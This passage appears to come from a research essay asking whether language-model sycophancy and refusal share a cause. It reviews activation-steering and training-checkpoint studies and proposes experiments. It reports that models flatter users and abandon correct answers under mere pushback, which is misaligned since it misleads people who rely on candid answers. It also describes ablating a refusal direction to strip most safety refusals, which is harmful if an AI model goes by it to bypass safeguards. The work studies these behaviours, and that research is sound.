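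The study didn't measure refusal. The AI judge scored agreement, correction, conflict avoidance, flattery, giving in and depth of reasoning. In one situation, a manager wants an employee to sign off on misleading financial results. An employee who declined would get lower scores for agreement and giving in, but the study wouldn't record a refusal. To measure refusal, researchers could give the same characters harmful requests. If the flatterer refused less than the conflict-avoidant character even though both agreed with users equally often, approval-seeking would be a more plausible link between refusal and sycophancy.

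### Common control and common cause

In Llama, moving activations along the arousal axis changes both refusal and sycophancy, which makes the axis a common control. Nobody has shown that it is also a common cause, meaning that ordinary differences along it lead the model to refuse in some conversations and agree in others.

The three modes of sycophancy show that directions in a model's activations can produce flattery even when the model doesn't need them to flatter. Adding eight flattery directions to the balanced character's activations reproduced about 98% of the intended shift. Removing up to 32 such directions while the model played the flatterer had little effect on what it was about to write.

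Llama's usual mechanism for refusal also seems to lie mostly outside the valence and arousal axes. Sun and colleagues built a refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues and found that it was nearly perpendicular (86.5°) to the plane containing both axes. Subtracting that direction at a strength of 0.30 lowered HarmBench refusal to 2.0%, whereas refusal was 59.5% when they raised arousal by the same amount. Sycophancy on Political Typology fell whether they added or subtracted the refusal direction, which doesn't suggest a simple trade-off between refusal and sycophancy.

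A common cause should produce natural variation along the axis that predicts both behaviours, but that isn't enough to prove one. Suppose a model has a refusal signal x and an agreement signal y. Each is either 0 or 2, and all four combinations are equally common, so the signals are unrelated. Now take the axis

a = (y − x) / √2

Steering upward along this axis raises agreement and lowers refusal. A conversation's position on the axis correlates at 0.71 with agreement and −0.71 with refusal, because the axis contains both signals. But knowing whether the model would refuse does not help predict whether it would agree.

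A stronger test would measure the model's position on the axis before it sees a request or claim. Researchers could write many different conversation openings, then add a harmful request to one copy of each and a false claim to another. If the axis drives both behaviors, openings that move the model higher on it should reduce refusal and increase sycophancy. Holding activations at a fixed position along the axis should weaken both effects.

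Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did something similar for harmful answers in *The Assistant Axis*. Their axis measures how far a model is from its usual assistant character. They used 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played various roles, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Models that had moved further from the assistant character during the opening tended to give harmful answers more often afterwards, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

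Lu and colleagues also kept activations from moving too far from the assistant end, which reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to elicit them through role-play. This doesn't necessarily mean the models refused more. When Lu and colleagues steered towards the assistant character, some models refused only slightly more often and mostly gave harmless answers instead. A test of whether refusal and sycophancy share a cause would therefore need to count refusals separately, and follow the same openings with false claims to see whether the model agrees with them.

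Researchers could test the arousal axis with existing prompts. Sun and colleagues put sentences such as "Your friend Bob is sick" before requests. All the sentences lowered both valence and arousal, and the one with the largest shift increased refusal by 30%. If arousal is a common cause, the same sentences should also make Llama less likely to adopt a user's opinion. If only refusal changes, that would suggest the model normally controls the two behaviours separately, even though steering can change both.

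## Did both behaviours come from training on human approval?

Preference training starts with two answers to the same prompt. A person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better answer, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices and then scores new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Both methods usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their rewards, r:

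P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training on human approval could teach both behaviours if raters prefer flattering answers in some comparisons and refusals in others. However, the approval might come from users for one behaviour and from evaluators for the other.

### The case that preferences reward sycophancy

According to Batzner and colleagues, Perez and colleagues introduced sycophancy in 2022 as a systematic bias caused by RLHF. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people and preference models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that many later papers repeated this explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training.

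A weak preference can have a large effect. The following calculation is the author's own and uses a standard result about preference training. If training maximises reward minus a penalty of weight β for drifting from the original model, then at the optimum

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If raters pick the sycophantic answer 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the odds of a sycophantic answer rise about 58-fold, so a model that gave one 10% of the time before training would give one 87% of the time afterwards. If raters instead picked the candid answer 60% of the time, the rate would fall from 10% to 0.2%. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the example shows why the content of the pairs matters so much.

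The preference pairs that developers use do seem to lean slightly towards sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured how far the answers in three preference datasets extend along a sycophancy direction. In all three, the preferred answers extended further on average than the rejected ones, and this was also true when they used the base model. In one dataset, though, the median difference was zero.

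### Which stage adds the behaviour?

Yang and colleagues then tested how much difference preference training makes. They used SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have released checkpoints from each stage of training. After pretraining on ordinary text, each model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finish with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

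The researchers ran three benchmarks. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues for a wrong one. The Perez questions test whether a model agrees with the user's stated opinions. ELEPHANT scores advice on whether it validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's premises.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
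|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
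| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion questions, came from RLVR, which isn't meant to reward approval. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most of the sycophancy and that preference training plays a secondary role.

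However, DPO had larger effects on some measures than the averages show. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, it raised the rate of avoiding direct guidance by 18.1 points for OLMo 3 and 15.7 points for Tülu 3. The ELEPHANT averages in the table don't include this measure. DPO also raised Tülu 3's agreement with users on philosophy from 77.2% to 90.4%. Preference training can therefore greatly increase one kind of sycophancy while barely changing the overall score.

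The base models' scores are also less informative than they look. On SycEval, the base models were more sycophantic than any later checkpoint of the same model, but in half of the tests their prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", which is close to an instruction to change the answer. On ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of their responses were coherent enough to count.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler form of pressure, in which the user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and offers no alternative. The tendency to give up a correct answer under this challenge came from post-training and was already present after SFT. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. For several models, the paper calls this compliance with the user's disagreement,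 because a model weighing evidence should give up its firm answers much less often than its loose ones. An approval-tracking mechanism could produce the same pattern, but SFT on examples of obliging assistants seems enough to explain it.

### When the sycophancy direction appears

A direction for sycophancy appears long before any of these stages. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers described a character called Alex with a given trait and let the model continue the text. They kept the coherent continuations that showed the trait and computed a difference-in-means vector between these and continuations about a character with the opposite trait.

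Researchers could build a working sycophancy vector after 0.22% of pretraining. The representation may have formed even earlier, but the model's text at earlier checkpoints was too poor for the method to work. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the corresponding vectors from the end of pretraining.

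This shows that a model learns to represent flatterers from ordinary text, which contains many of them, but not that the model flatters anyone by default. Similarly, a model that can write a convincing villain has a representation of villainy, but that doesn't mean it acts like a villain by default.

The effect of steering towards sycophancy rose after SFT and fell after DPO, the opposite of what we might expect if preference training mainly amplified sycophancy. But steering effects measure how much steering adds to the model's usual behaviour, so a model can be more sycophantic by default and still respond less to steering. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the same DPO stage slightly raised OLMo 3's usual level of sycophancy on all three benchmarks.

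Yang and colleagues built directions only for the base and final checkpoints, so their results can't show which training stage changed the direction. The results suggest that training changes it less in some models than in others. When the researchers ranked training datasets by how far their text extended along each direction, the base and final rankings correlated at 0.91 in OLMo 3 but only 0.18 in Tülu 3. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, in OLMo 2, SFT largely established the directions for cues that make the model change its answer. Models could learn the concept of sycophancy in pretraining and then learn during SFT to connect it to what users say.

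### What the training data can and can't show

Yang and colleagues also used these scores to argue that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy than preference training does. The two kinds of data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also all SFT datasets.

This is the weakest part of their case. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of maths problems about invented people. In a typical one, a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his herd to check a news report, and the answer sets out the calculation without flattering him. The score seems to reflect something other than flattery, perhaps named characters or a friendly tone. Counting examples also understates the effect of preference training, where the model learns from the difference between two answers, so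 a single pair may change a model more than a single SFT example does.

Human approval could also influence a model through SFT. Other language models, already trained on preferences, wrote much of the SFT data, so a model that imitates their answers could inherit sycophancy that human raters once rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They found that a dataset of human preferences scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data, but this is little evidence of what the other models learned. Their results are good evidence against blaming the preference stage of these three models, but much weaker evidence against blaming human approval.

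### Where refusal enters training

At least some models also learn to refuse before preference training. OLMo 3's SFT data include WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two datasets built around harmful requests. A model can learn to refuse by imitating refusals, without anyone comparing two answers.

It is less clear whether the refusal direction exists even earlier. Arditi and colleagues measured how closely the base models' activations aligned with the directions they had found in chat models. The pattern of alignment across harmful and harmless instructions was much the same in base and chat models, so they suggest that safety training repurposes an existing direction. But the pattern could reflect harmfulness rather than refusal.

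Intervening is a better test. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports what happened when researchers built a direction in a base model and used it to change the corresponding chat model. The scores below run from 0 (no refusals) to 1:

| Test on the chat model | No intervention | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, harmless requests, direction added | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
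| Gemma-2-9B, harmless requests, direction added | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, harmful requests, direction ablated | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests, direction ablated | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The paper's conclusion that neither base direction works is fair for Gemma, but in Qwen, ablating the base direction removed most refusals. Refusal may therefore build on a direction from pretraining in some models but mostly not in others.

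Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared training stages of one small model, OLMo 2 1B. The refusal direction had a negligible effect in the base model, but it controlled refusal by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. Its geometry stayed much the same through the later stages.

The training method also affects the refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three methods in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: ordinary SFT, a variant called Ra-SFT, and ORPO, which combines imitation with preference comparisons. Each method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other two methods produced. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction, so adding preference comparisons changed the direction less than switching from ordinary SFT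 to Ra-SFT did.

Preference training can still change how much a model refuses. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six copies of a model that were given different data at the end of pretraining. All six refused at similar rates after SFT, but their rates diverged after the same DPO recipe, and the copy labelled "safety" refused harmful requests most consistently. What a model learns from approval seems to depend on what it learned before, even when the earlier differences don't show in its behaviour.

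### Why a shared origin wouldn't settle the question

Even if preference training strengthened both refusal and sycophancy, the model could still represent them separately, because training adjusts whatever makes the preferred answer more likely. Training on a pair of essay reviews could strengthen quite different features from training on a pair of replies to a bomb-maker. In OLMo 3, a single training stage (DPO) pushed two forms of sycophancy in opposite directions. On one set of Reddit posts, it made the model avoid direct guidance more often but accept the poster's framing 17.2 points less often.

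Finding a direction in a chat model that increases agreement and reduces refusal would be evidence of a shared representation, but not that approval training had created it. Pretraining could produce such a direction before the developer collects any preference data, because novels and forums contain plenty of obliging characters who agree with everyone and do whatever anyone asks.

Yang and colleagues' dataset scores give a rough look at both behaviours in one training run. If refusal were simply the opposite of sycophancy, examples of refusal should score low on the sycophancy direction. In OLMo 3, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix scored 0.033 and 0.036, slightly below the SFT average of 0.052. CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, scored 0.041. In Tülu 3, however, CoCoNot scored 0.045, three times the SFT average and the fourth-highest score of any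 dataset. These scores don't clearly support a simple opposition, but they can't settle the question, because the same measure ranks the example about Mr. Johnson's cows highest.

### Following both directions through the same checkpoints

No published study seems to have tracked both a refusal direction and a sycophancy direction through the same checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from two different models, with sycophancy vectors from OLMo 3 7B and refusal directions from OLMo 2 1B.

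OLMo 3 would suit the comparison because its base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints are all public. At each checkpoint, researchers could build directions for refusal, agreement and praise, measure the cosines between them, and steer the model with each. They would need to keep the text format the same, because switching from plain text to a chat template also changes activations. Base models seldom refuse, so researchers would have to supply the refusals used to build the base model's refusal direction. Testing an unrelated pair of traits in the same way would show how much directions converge or diverge during training in general.

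| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The directions overlap in the base model and stay that way | The shared representation comes from pretraining text |
| The overlap first appears after SFT | Imitating assistants links the behaviours, perhaps with approval inherited from the models that wrote the examples |
| The overlap first appears after DPO | Preference training may have linked them |
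| Both behaviours change after DPO, but the directions never overlap | The same training signal acts on separate representations |
| The behaviours change at different stages and the directions never overlap | The behaviours probably have separate origins |

Even the third result would be only a correlation, because DPO training changes many behaviours at once. Researchers could follow it up by training two copies of the same SFT checkpoint, one on pairs in which raters preferred agreement and the other on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. None of the pairs would include harmful requests. If the copy trained to agree then refused fewer harmful requests than the other, learning to please raters would have changed how often the model refuses without any examples of refusal. A general tendency to comply with requests could produce the same difference, so the pairs should also include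 unrequested praise.
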